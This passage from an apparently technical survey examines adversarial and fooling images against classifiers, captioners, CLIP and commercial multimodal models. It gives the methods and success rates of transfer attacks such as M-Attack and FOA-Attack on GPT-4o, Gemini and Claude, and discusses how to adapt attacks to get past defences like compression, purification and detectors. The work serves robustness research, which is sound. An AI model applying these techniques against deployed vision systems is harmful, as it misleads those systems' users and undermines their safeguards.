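Nguyen and colleagues suggested that a generative model might be harder to fool, because one could discount a confident label whenever the probability of the image, $p(X)$, was very low. They left this as a hypothesis because generative models at the time couldn't handle images as large as those in ImageNet.

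Fooling a captioner doesn't test a model of the joint density $p(S, I) = p(S \mid I)\,p(I)$, because a captioner supplies only the first factor. Combining it with any $p(I)$, even one that makes static more probable than photographs, would leave its captions unchanged. In this respect it is a discriminative model like AlexNet, except that it outputs sentences instead of labels.

Switching to a generative model isn't enough either, if one then looks only at its label. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) is a typical case. *Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* starts from the density of the image under each class and applies Bayes' rule:

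$$p(y \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid y)\,p(y)}{\sum_{\hat{y}} p(x \mid \hat{y})\,p(\hat{y})}$$

Dividing by the denominator, $p(x)$, removes the information about how probable the image is. Suppose there are only two classes, equally common, and a photograph has log-densities of −5,000 and −5,010 under them. The first class gets a probability of 99.995%. It gets the same probability for a strange image with log-densities of −10,000 and −10,010. Detecting that the second image is strange requires checking $p(x)$ separately. The hypothesis therefore raises the questions of whether a generative classifier's labels are harder to change and whether $p(x)$ can be used to detect an attack.

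### A generative classifier for ImageNet

Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues (2020) examined both questions on ImageNet in *Generative Classifiers as a Basis for Trustworthy Image Classification*. They used an invertible network, which turns an image into a code with as many numbers as the image and can turn the code back into the image. Each class has its own bell-shaped cluster of codes. The density of an image under a class depends on how close its code is to the centre of that cluster, with a correction for how much the network stretches or compresses the space.

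The setting $\beta$ controlled how much the training favoured correct labels over an accurate model of the images. With $\beta = 2$, the network labelled 71.73% of test photographs correctly, compared with 77.40% for an ordinary ResNet-50. Larger values of $\beta$ closed most of this gap but made the model of the images worse.

To detect strange images, the team flagged any image whose density was too low or too high compared with the training images. The upper limit is needed because earlier work had found that such models give some unfamiliar images an unnaturally high density. The team tested the detector on damaged photographs, where a score of 100 means perfect detection and 50 means guessing. With $\beta = 2$ it averaged 73.6, but scores ranged from 94.8 for random noise to 30.9 for added snow.

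These results suggest that such a detector might catch fooling images made of static. It is less certain to catch an almost black SPOOF image, because an image with so little in it is easy to predict and could have an unusually high density. In that case, the upper limit on density might catch it. Mackowiak and colleagues did not test fooling images.

They did attack photographs, using Carlini and Wagner's method. Changing the label took roughly twice as large a perturbation as on ResNet-50. In some attacks they added a loss term that rewarded evading the detector. These attacks needed even larger perturbations, and the detector still worked reasonably well in some cases, but the attacks did not fail altogether. For this model and perturbed photographs, the answer to both questions is a partial yes.

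That was already better than some earlier results that Mackowiak and colleagues cite, in which generative classifiers detected attacks on handwritten digits but not on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes.

### Diffusion classifiers

Since then, diffusion models have become a common basis for generative classifiers. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and Chen, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model*, turned one into a classifier. (The first author is not the Chen of Show-and-Fool.) The method adds known noise $\epsilon$ to the image at many strengths $t$. For each class $y$, the model then predicts the noise on the assumption that the image belongs to that class, and the class with the smallest error wins:

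$$L_y(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\epsilon, t}\big[w_t \lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, y) - \epsilon \rVert_2^2\big], \qquad p(y \mid x) \approx \frac{\exp(-L_y(x))}{\sum_{\hat{y}} \exp(-L_{\hat{y}}(x))}$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image, $\epsilon_\theta$ is the model's prediction and $w_t$ weights the noise levels. We can use the error in place of the density because, apart from a small constant, $-L_y(x)$ is a lower bound on $\log p(x \mid y)$.

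They also tried taking five gradient steps to raise an image's probability under the model, $p(x)$, before classifying it, changing each colour value by at most 8 levels. This repairs a suspicious image, whereas Nguyen and colleagues had proposed distrusting it. The table shows the percentage of 512 CIFAR-10 photographs classified correctly. In the third column, the attacker could change each colour value by up to 8 levels. In the fourth, the attacker shifted pixels slightly instead of recolouring them.

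| Classifier | No attack | Recolouring | Shifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint energy-based model | 92.90 | 8.20 | 0.05 |
| Diffusion classifier | 93.55 | 35.94 | 93.55 |
| Preparatory step, ordinary classifier | 87.89 | 71.68 | 87.50 |
| Preparatory step, diffusion classifier | 89.85 | 75.67 | 89.45 |
| Best classifier trained on recoloured images | 93.36 | 70.90 | 2.93 |

The joint energy-based model estimates the density that Nguyen and colleagues had in mind, $p(y, X)$, but recolouring defeated it almost completely. Two other generative classifiers got every attacked photograph wrong. So a generative model does not in itself protect against these attacks, at least when one uses only its label.

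The diffusion classifier did better, especially against shifted pixels, which had no effect on its accuracy. Against recolouring, most of the improvement came from the preparatory step, which also raised an ordinary classifier's accuracy to 71.68%. This supports the idea that information about $p(x)$ is useful, though not in the way Nguyen and colleagues described.

Chen, Dong and colleagues also calculated that an optimal diffusion classifier, fitted to the test photographs as well as the training photographs, would withstand these attacks 100% of the time. This classifier can compare an attacked photograph with the original, so its perfect score is little evidence of how well a model could do on photographs it has never seen.

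### Objections and newer results

The most serious objection is that a defence that makes random choices can look stronger than it is, because an attacker may optimise an image against one set of choices and then face another. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) examines purification, in which a diffusion model cleans an image before an ordinary classifier labels it. When the attack and the test used the same random choices, accuracy under attack was only 23.7% on CIFAR-10 and 29.5% on ImageNet. The paper concludes that purification does give protection, but much less than earlier work had claimed.

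This applies only indirectly to the diffusion classifier, which doesn't clean the image first. But its preparatory step is a kind of purification, and Chen, Dong and colleagues credit part of the step's success to its randomness. They checked for this problem and found that the gradients of the full method varied little from run to run, and that an attack that also tried to keep the image probable did no better than their standard one. But they could compute exact gradients only for a version with one preparatory step, where accuracy was 69.53%. The 75.67% accuracy with five steps was measured using approximate gradients.

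Another approach combines a joint model with training on attacked images. *Your Classifier Can Do More* (2025) reports 68.76% accuracy under attack and 90.39% without an attack. A joint energy-based model without such training reached only 8.20% in the earlier test, so much of the robustness probably comes from the training, although the two experiments may not be comparable. The method also requires a lot of computation, and applying it to large datasets remains an unsolved problem, according to the paper.

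Classifiers that score well on RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, still depend on training with attacked images, according to *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026). That paper uses diffusion models only to improve the training of an ordinary classifier, which avoids the extra computation a diffusion classifier needs for each image.

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) gives a reason to expect more from generative models than these results show. A discriminative model can rely on a shortcut, a feature that happens to separate the classes in the training data, while a generative model has to account for the whole image. For example, red stitching on a white background may be enough for a discriminative model to choose the label "baseball", but a generative model also has to account for the rest of the ball being missing.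 In the paper's tests, generative classifiers consistently coped better with images and texts that differed from the training data. Mackowiak and colleagues had found no such advantage on damaged ImageNet photographs, possibly because they used a different kind of model, and neither result is about deliberate attacks.

All the attacks on generative classifiers described here started from photographs. Gupta and colleagues point out that a perturbation corrupts a natural image, whereas a fooling image rarely contains anything related to its class at any stage of the search. A low $p(X)$ should be easier to notice in a fooling image than in a photograph whose pixel values changed by a few levels. Nguyen and colleagues' hypothesis was about fooling images, so these experiments do not test it.

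The approach is harder to apply to captions than to class labels. A text-to-image model could in principle supply $p(I \mid S)$, but the denominator in Bayes' rule would be a sum over every possible sentence. In practice, the model could only rank a shortlist of captions from another source. If that source were the captioner under attack, the shortlist might not include a correct description. For the altered stop sign, all three of the captioner's best captions were about a teddy bear.

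## Transfer to other models, and defences

Most of the attacks described so far optimised an image on the target captioner itself. An attacker without access to the target can optimise the image on another model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it has the same effect on both. Keeping a model's weights secret therefore only protects it against images that don't transfer.

### From Show and Tell to Show, Attend and Tell

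Chen and colleagues tested transfer between the two older captioners. They ran Show-and-Fool on Show and Tell with 1,000 photographs, kept the images that produced exactly the target caption, and gave them to Show, Attend and Tell. They repeated this with different values of the margin $\epsilon$ in the hinge loss and the weight $c$ on the sentence loss.

They did not require an exact match from the second captioner, since two models can describe the same scene in different words. Even for unaltered photographs, the two models' captions had a BLEU-1 of only 0.649 against each other. That score is the baseline for the test, because if Show, Attend and Tell responded to an altered image just as it would to a photograph of the target scene, its caption would overlap with the target by only about that much.

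| Margin $\epsilon$ | Weight $c$ | L2 distortion | BLEU-1 against the target | BLEU-1 against the caption of the unaltered photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3.268 | 0.395 | 0.474 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 4.474 | 0.484 | 0.347 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 10.952 | 0.527 | 0.337 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 21.778 | 0.534 | 0.339 |

In the first row, the new captions were still closer to the old description than to the target, so the attack mostly failed to transfer. A larger margin helps because a small lead on one model can disappear on another with slightly different weights. A margin of 5 requires each target word to be about 150 times as probable as any other word, compared with 2.7 times for a margin of 1.

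Transfer requires larger changes to the photograph. The typical change per colour value rises from about 0.8 levels out of 256 in the first row to 5.4 in the last. The final increase in the margin, from 5 to 10, doubles the distortion but adds only 0.007 to BLEU-1.

The margin may also explain why the log-likelihood loss, which has none, transferred less well. With $c$ at 1,000, it reached a BLEU-1 of 0.500. Chen and colleagues compare this with the last row of the table, where the distortion was twice as large. The row with a margin of 5 is a fairer comparison because the distortion was nearly the same, and the hinge loss still scored higher there, at 0.527.

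### How easily the images transferred

Chen and colleagues conclude that the images transfer easily, because 0.534 is close to 0.649 and most of the remaining difference comes from the two models' different wording. The result is less favourable on BLEU-4, which also counts matching runs of words: 0.245 against a yardstick of 0.352.

Neither comparison accounts for the overlap that even unrelated captions have. The captions before and after the attack, compared in the last row of the table, give a rough estimate of this overlap, 0.339 on BLEU-1 and 0.066 on BLEU-4. On both metrics, the attack's score is 63% of the way from that estimate to the yardstick. The images clearly transfer, but "easily" is too strong, because the yardstick already allows for differences in wording, so they can't explain the remaining gap.

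An average of 63% could mean that most images transferred completely and the rest not at all, or that nearly all transferred in part. Chen and colleagues don't report how many captions had the right subject. They show four examples, selected as highly transferable. In one, the target "A black cat laying on top of a suitcase" became "A black and white cat sitting on a bed with a bag of luggage". All four captions have the right main subject, but none matches the target exactly.

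The test was also fairly easy, because the two captioners had more in common than many pairs do. Both used an Inception-v3 encoder and were trained on the same MSCOCO captions, although their encoders had different weights after training and their decoders took input from different layers.

Chen and colleagues say that their images also fool a third captioner, NeuralTalk2, but the evidence is unclear. They report a BLEU-4 of 0.440 and a METEOR of 0.473 "between the original and transferred adversarial captions", at a distortion of 38. If "original" means the captions of the unaltered photographs, scores this high would mean that the captions had hardly changed. If it means the target captions, the images transferred better than one would expect from how closely the other two captioners agree on unaltered photographs, which is possible but surprising.

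### Transfer to vision-language models

*Improving Adversarial Transferability in MLLMs via Dynamic Vision-Language Alignment Attack* (2025) also optimises photographs to produce a chosen output text from multimodal large language models (MLLMs). It optimises them on one open model and tests them on others, using several versions of BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA. While optimising, it keeps altering the attention in the part that connects the image encoder to the language model, so that the image can't depend on one exact connection. BLIP-2, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4 have the same image encoder, so transfer from one of them to LLaVA, which has a different one, is stronger evidence than transfer among the three.

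Attacks on commercial models usually aim at a picture instead of a text. The attacker chooses a target picture $x_{\text{tar}}$ and changes a photograph $x$ until several public encoders $f_1, \dots, f_m$ give the result $x'$ similar features:

$$\min_{x'} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \big[1 - \cos\big(f_i(x'), f_i(x_{\text{tar}})\big)\big] \quad \text{with each colour value changed by at most } \varepsilon$$

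This attack matches features as Mimic and Fool does, but with several encoders at once. The attacker hopes that features the public encoders agree on will also influence the commercial model's hidden encoder. The attacker can control what the model describes, but not the sentence it uses.

*A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* introduces M-Attack, which at each step compares a random part of the photograph, rather than the whole image, with the target picture. Matching whole images brought the features closest to the target on the public encoders but transferred worst to the commercial models. A closer match on the encoders used for the search can therefore mean that the image is overfitted to them.

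The test used 100 photographs and allowed each colour value to change by up to 16 levels. Each commercial model described the altered photograph and the target picture, and a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. An attack counted as a success if the score was above 0.3. Attacks succeeded for 95% of photographs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, 78% on Google's Gemini 2.0 and 29% on Anthropic's Claude 3.5. With a limit of 4 levels, the rates fell to 26%, 11% and 1%.

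The success rate is much lower under a stricter measure. People had assigned a few keywords to each target picture, such as "kid, eating, cake". GPT-4o's description contained at least one of them in 82% of cases but all of them in only 13%.

### What counts as a successful transfer

Jia, Gao and colleagues (2025) raised the threshold to 0.5 in *Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs via Feature Optimal Alignment*. (The first author is not the Jia who studied caption length.) The judging model is told to score two descriptions between 0.3 and 0.5 if they share a general theme but differ in content, and between 0.5 and 0.7 if they have the same subject but some details are missing. The lower threshold therefore counts some descriptions of a different subject as successes.

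Their method, FOA-Attack, also matches local features. It groups each image's patch features into a few clusters, then uses a calculation called optimal transport to pair the altered photograph's clusters with the target picture's so that the total mismatch is as small as possible. It also gives more weight to the public encoder on which the attack is progressing most slowly. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, on 1,000 photographs at four thresholds.

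| Model | Above 0.3 | Above 0.5 | Above 0.7 | Above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 95.3 | 79.6 | 62.5 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 94.8 | 75.1 | 57.9 | 11.2 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 86.7 | 53.4 | 41.5 | 4.9 |
| Claude 3.7 | 36.4 | 15.8 | 9.6 | 0.4 |

The same images can thus support a claim of 95% or 11% on GPT-4o, depending on the column used. The 0.5 column is probably the most informative for changing the subject of a description. Even the last column is more lenient than the exact match that Chen and colleagues required on Show and Tell, because the judge ignores differences in wording.

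FOA-Attack did better than M-Attack on every model in the table, but part of its advantage comes from a second attempt with five clusters when the first, with three, fails. In a test on 100 photographs, M-Attack succeeded on GPT-4o 73% of the time, FOA-Attack with three clusters 76%, and FOA-Attack with the second attempt 81%. If the attacker learns of a failure by querying the commercial model, the method relies on feedback from that model and isn't a pure transfer attack.

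Models that reason at length before answering were no safer. FOA-Attack succeeded on 81% of photographs with OpenAI's o3, the same rate as with GPT-4o in the 100-photograph test. Jia and colleagues suggest that this is because the reasoning takes place in text, after the image encoder has passed on the wrong features.

### Newer commercial models

Newer models are still vulnerable. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tests M-Attack-V2, the successor to M-Attack, on large vision-language models (LVLMs), including some released in the past few months. The attack succeeded in 60% of cases on GPT-6 Astra, 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol and 97% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. On Claude Sonnet 5.5, 48% of the descriptions contained every keyword, compared with 13% for the original M-Attack on GPT-4o.

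In the 2025 tests Claude was the hardest of the commercial models to fool, but here it was easier to fool than either GPT model. The strongest earlier attacks already reached 85% to 87% on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and at most 45% on the two GPT models, so the improved attack isn't the main reason. A model's resistance in one generation is therefore a poor guide to its resistance in the next. *Pushing the Frontier* also reports a study in which human viewers found the altered photographs comparable to those of the original M-Attack, but this doesn't show that they looked the same as the unaltered photographs.

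In individual examples, the transfer is sometimes only partial. In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026), GPT-5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all described an altered photograph of a panda as a dog. When a photograph of a bird was altered with a picture of scissors as the target, the descriptions only moved towards metallic or scissor-like features. In an example from *SGHA-Attack* (2026), GPT-4o described a monkey as a baseball player preparing to pitch.

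All these attacks start from photographs. Fooling images evolved against one classifier usually got a different label from a classifier of another design, and nobody seems to have measured whether a fooling image made for one captioner works on another. Transfer is still likely between two captioners with exactly the same encoder, because an image that imitates the features of a photograph will imitate them for both decoders.

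### How researchers tested the defences

A defence can look strong because the attacker didn't know about it. In an adapted test, the attacker knows about the defence and runs a new search with it in place. The table shows which kind of image researchers used to test each defence and whether they adapted the attack.

| Defence | Model it protects | Tested on | Adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothing, compressing or cleaning the image | Vision-language models | Perturbed photographs | No |
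| Training the encoder on attacked images | Vision-language models | Perturbed photographs | Yes |
| Rejecting improbable images | ImageNet classifier | Perturbed photographs | Yes |
| Adding a class for fooling images | Classifiers | Fooling images | Yes |
| Adding a label for unnatural images | CLIP | Fooling images | Yes |
| Moving image and text vectors closer together | CLIP | Fooling images | Yes |

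None of these tests used both kinds of image, and the three defences tested on fooling images were used to protect models that don't write captions. We therefore have mostly indirect evidence of how well a captioner can resist a fooling image.

### Changing the image before captioning

The simplest defence alters every image before the model receives it, to try to destroy the attacker's changes while keeping the picture. Jia and colleagues tested three kinds of smoothing, as well as JPEG compression and ComDefend, a neural network that compresses and rebuilds images. With ComDefend, FOA-Attack still succeeded in 61% of cases on GPT-4o and 55% on GPT-4.1, while M-Attack's success rate fell below 10%. On the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, FOA-Attack succeeded in 25% of cases, compared with 70.7% in the main test without a defence. With JPEG compression, FOA-Attack's success rate stayed above 50%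 on the commercial models.

As with the retrained ResNet-50, a test with only the weaker attack would have made the defence look far better than it is.

*SGHA-Attack* also tested its images against JPEG compression, ComDefend, a reduction to four bits per colour, and DiffPure, which cleans an image with a diffusion model. It reports that they still produced the target content much more often than those of an earlier attack, COA. It attributes this to making changes that carry the target's meaning, rather than adding fragile noise.

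Reducing the number of colours in an image is not a reliable defence, because larger changes can survive it. Four bits per colour leave 16 levels, spaced 17 of the original levels apart. Rounding to these would erase most changes of half an original level, such as those of Show-and-Fool. But a change of 16 original levels, the most that M-Attack allows, will usually make a value round to a different level.

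Neither group adapted its attack to these defences, so a determined attacker could probably achieve higher success rates. Adapting an evolutionary search is especially simple because the search needs only a score. An attacker who knows how a service processes images can process each candidate the same way before scoring it.

Fooling images may be more fragile than perturbed photographs if the attacker hasn't prepared for processing such as blurring. In *CLIPMasterPrints*, the first version of their paper on fooling CLIP, Freiberger, Kun and colleagues (2023) blurred one square of their evolved image at a time. Wherever the square was, the image's CLIP scores for the targeted paintings fell by 0.10 to 0.15, bringing them close to those of random noise. The same blurring affected the real paintings' scores much less.

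The SPOOF images of Gupta and colleagues should be fragile too, because a median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value among its neighbours, would turn nearly all of their isolated dots black. However, if the search ran each candidate through the filter, isolated dots would no longer help, and the search might produce larger spots instead. Nobody seems to have tried this on a captioner.

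### Training the encoder on attacked images

Adversarial fine-tuning continues a model's training on images that an attack has just altered. In vision-language models, the image encoder is the natural place to apply it, since the attacks work by changing the encoder's features. Later work builds on two methods for CLIP's encoder, which many of these models use. One of them, TeCoA (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which Chengzhi Mao and colleagues introduced in 2022, trains the encoder so that an attacked photograph still matches the name of its own class better than the names of other classes.

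FARE (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), which Christian Schlarmann and colleagues introduced in 2024, needs no class names. It trains a new encoder $f$ to give an attacked photograph the features that the original encoder $f_0$ gave the clean one:

$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_x \Big[\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty \le \varepsilon} \lVert f(x + \delta) - f_0(x) \rVert_2^2\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which searches for the change $\delta$ that moves the features furthest, and the outer minimum is the training. Since $\delta = 0$ is allowed, the new encoder must also stay close to the old one on clean photographs, so the language model can use the new features without retraining.

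Both methods make descriptions of ordinary photographs somewhat worse, though FARE generally does so less than TeCoA. Some loss is expected because the encoder must give almost the same features to every image within the limit $\varepsilon$ of the original, and the fine textures that distinguish similar objects can be smaller than that limit. A higher limit gives more protection but reduces accuracy further.

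In the experiment by Malik, Naseer and Khan, gradient attacks on LLaVA-1.5 largely failed once the model had such an encoder, which is encouraging for this approach. Although the experiment was small, it is stronger evidence than the tests of compression because the attacker could compute gradients through the defended model.

The protection also depends on the size of the change. FARE's encoders were trained to withstand changes of up to 2 or 4 levels per colour value, while the transfer attacks on commercial models use up to 16. Training for 16 levels would probably reduce accuracy much more.

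The training objective controls the encoder's features only close to photographs, so it doesn't guarantee protection against fooling images evolved from noise, which are far from any photograph. The training might still help if it makes the encoder less sensitive to static in general, but nobody seems to have tested it on fooling images.

### Detecting unnatural images

A detector in front of the captioner could refuse any image $X$ whose probability $p(X)$ is too low, which would apply an idea from Nguyen and colleagues to captioning. The closest test of this used a detector by Mackowiak, Köthe and colleagues, which made attacks on a classifier harder but didn't stop them.

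An attacker who knows about the detector can add the image's probability to the fitness and raise

$$\log p(S \mid I) + \lambda \log p(I)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, this is the logarithm of the joint density $p(S, I)$. A search from noise would then have to find an image that looks natural and makes the sentence likely, and the simplest such image may be one that really shows what the sentence says. In that case the defence has worked, because the caption would be correct. A perturbed photograph already looks natural, so the same detector should be less effective against it.

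Another possible check is to compare the captions from two models, and the transfer results of Chen and colleagues help to assess it. When an image is optimised on Show and Tell with the smallest margin and weight, the two models' captions overlap by only 0.395 on average, well below the 0.649 for ordinary photographs. With the largest margin and weight, the overlap is 0.534, and many attacked images would be hard to tell from ordinary photographs that the two models caption differently. An attacker who can optimise the image on both models could make the difference even smaller.

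### A special label for unnatural images

Freiberger and colleagues tried to teach CLIP to recognise fooling images. They added a label for "off-manifold" images, meaning those outside the range of natural pictures, and fine-tuned CLIP for one pass through ImageNet. They added one image of random noise and one fooling image to each batch of photographs, and trained CLIP to match both to the new label.

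After each training step, CMA-ES, the evolution strategy that had produced the original fooling image, ran for one more iteration to adapt the image to the updated CLIP model. A pass through about 1.3 million photographs in batches of 20 takes about 65,000 steps, so CMA-ES ran for about as many iterations.

The new label worked on noise and on the original fooling image, which afterwards scored far below real photographs for the targeted classes. But when Freiberger and colleagues started a new search from scratch against the retrained model, the new label did not suppress the resulting image, which scored about as high as an average photograph of each class.

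The training therefore seems to have covered only the images around one evolving solution. Classifiers retrained with a fooling class had a similar weakness, as new searches usually fooled them again. Freiberger and colleagues used a single pass, a very low learning rate and one fooling image at a time, so longer training with many separate searches might work better.

### Moving image and text vectors closer together

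Freiberger and colleagues had more success with a change that needs no training. CLIP places image vectors and text vectors in separate regions, and because of this modality gap, even a well-matched pair scores only about 0.3 out of a maximum of 1. They argue that this allows an unnatural image to match many texts better than any photograph does.

To narrow the gap, they computed the average image vector $\bar{x}$ and the average text vector $\bar{y}$ and moved every vector towards the other side:

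$$x_i' = x_i - \lambda(\bar{x} - \bar{y}), \qquad y_i' = y_i + \lambda(\bar{x} - \bar{y})$$

The difference between the two averages is multiplied by $1 - 2\lambda$. The chosen value, $\lambda = 0.25$, halves the difference, as a compromise between closing the gap and keeping CLIP's accuracy. The table shows the percentage of real photographs of the 25 targeted classes that scored lower than the fooling image.

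| Search method | Fooling image made for | Original CLIP | CLIP with the smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Original CLIP | 97.90 | 1.28 |
| Gradients | Original CLIP | 91.36 | 3.04 |
| Evolution | CLIP with the smaller gap | 48.49 | 38.64 |
| Gradients | CLIP with the smaller gap | 47.85 | 34.33 |

(The gradient search was weaker in this version of the paper than in the later one, where it outscored evolution.)

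The old fooling images became almost useless, and new searches against the altered model did much less well than before. Freiberger and colleagues call the defence effective and see the result as support for their explanation that the gap makes CLIP vulnerable. The defence is clearly better than the special label, but it is still a problem that an unrecognisable image beats more than a third of the real photographs.

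The defence is unlikely to help a captioner. CLIP's score compares an image vector with a text vector, so the gap between the two kinds of vector affects it, but a captioner's decoder reads the image features directly. Subtracting the same vector from every image's features removes no information, and a decoder trained on the shifted features could learn to add it back. The transfer attacks on commercial models would also avoid the gap, because they match images with images.

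### Teaching a captioner not to describe

For a captioner, the equivalent of a "fooling image" class would be a learned refusal. The developer would add unrecognisable images to the training data, pair each with the same answer, such as "This image shows nothing recognisable" or a special word that means no description, and train as usual. No one seems to have published an experiment that does this with fooling images. The closest is the special label for CLIP, which only scores texts and doesn't generate them.

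If the refusal is a single word and the captioner gives it probability $r$ at the first position, all other captions together have a likelihood of at most $1 - r$. When $r$ is 0.999, no target sentence can have a likelihood above 0.001, and greedy decoding returns the refusal.

An attacker has to overcome the refusal at only one position, the first word. For $r = 0.999$, the first word of the target has a loss of at least 6.9, compared with about 21 or more for an ordinary ten-word caption, so the refusal adds about as much difficulty as a few extra words. The sentence likelihood already includes the first word, so the search would work against the refusal without any change to the fitness. The defence would succeed only if the refusal stayed probable throughout a new search, and the special label for CLIP failed that test.

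The developer could instead pair strange images with true descriptions, such as "random noise" for static. This would train the decoder to use the features of strange images, whereas learning to refuse only requires it to separate strange images from ordinary ones. It is not known whether this would make the captioner harder to fool.

Commercial models sometimes give answers of this kind already. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* examined the descriptions that models gave when three earlier attacks failed, and counted the vague ones, which used words such as "blurry" or "abstract". Depending on the attack, vague descriptions made up 6% to 21% of the failures on GPT-4o, 11% to 29% on Claude 3.5 and 45% to 76% on Gemini 2.0. The images were perturbed photographs, and a vague answer doesn't mean that the model had learned to refuse. But the results suggest that a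 model can describe the disturbance in an image instead of making a confident mistake.

A fair test of a learned refusal would train the captioner to refuse one kind of fooling image, such as CPPN patterns, and then run new searches with static and with single pixels. It would also count false refusals on blurred photographs, abstract paintings and medical scans. False refusals would be a serious problem for blind users, who can't easily check whether a photograph is in focus and may depend on the captioner to tell them what it shows.
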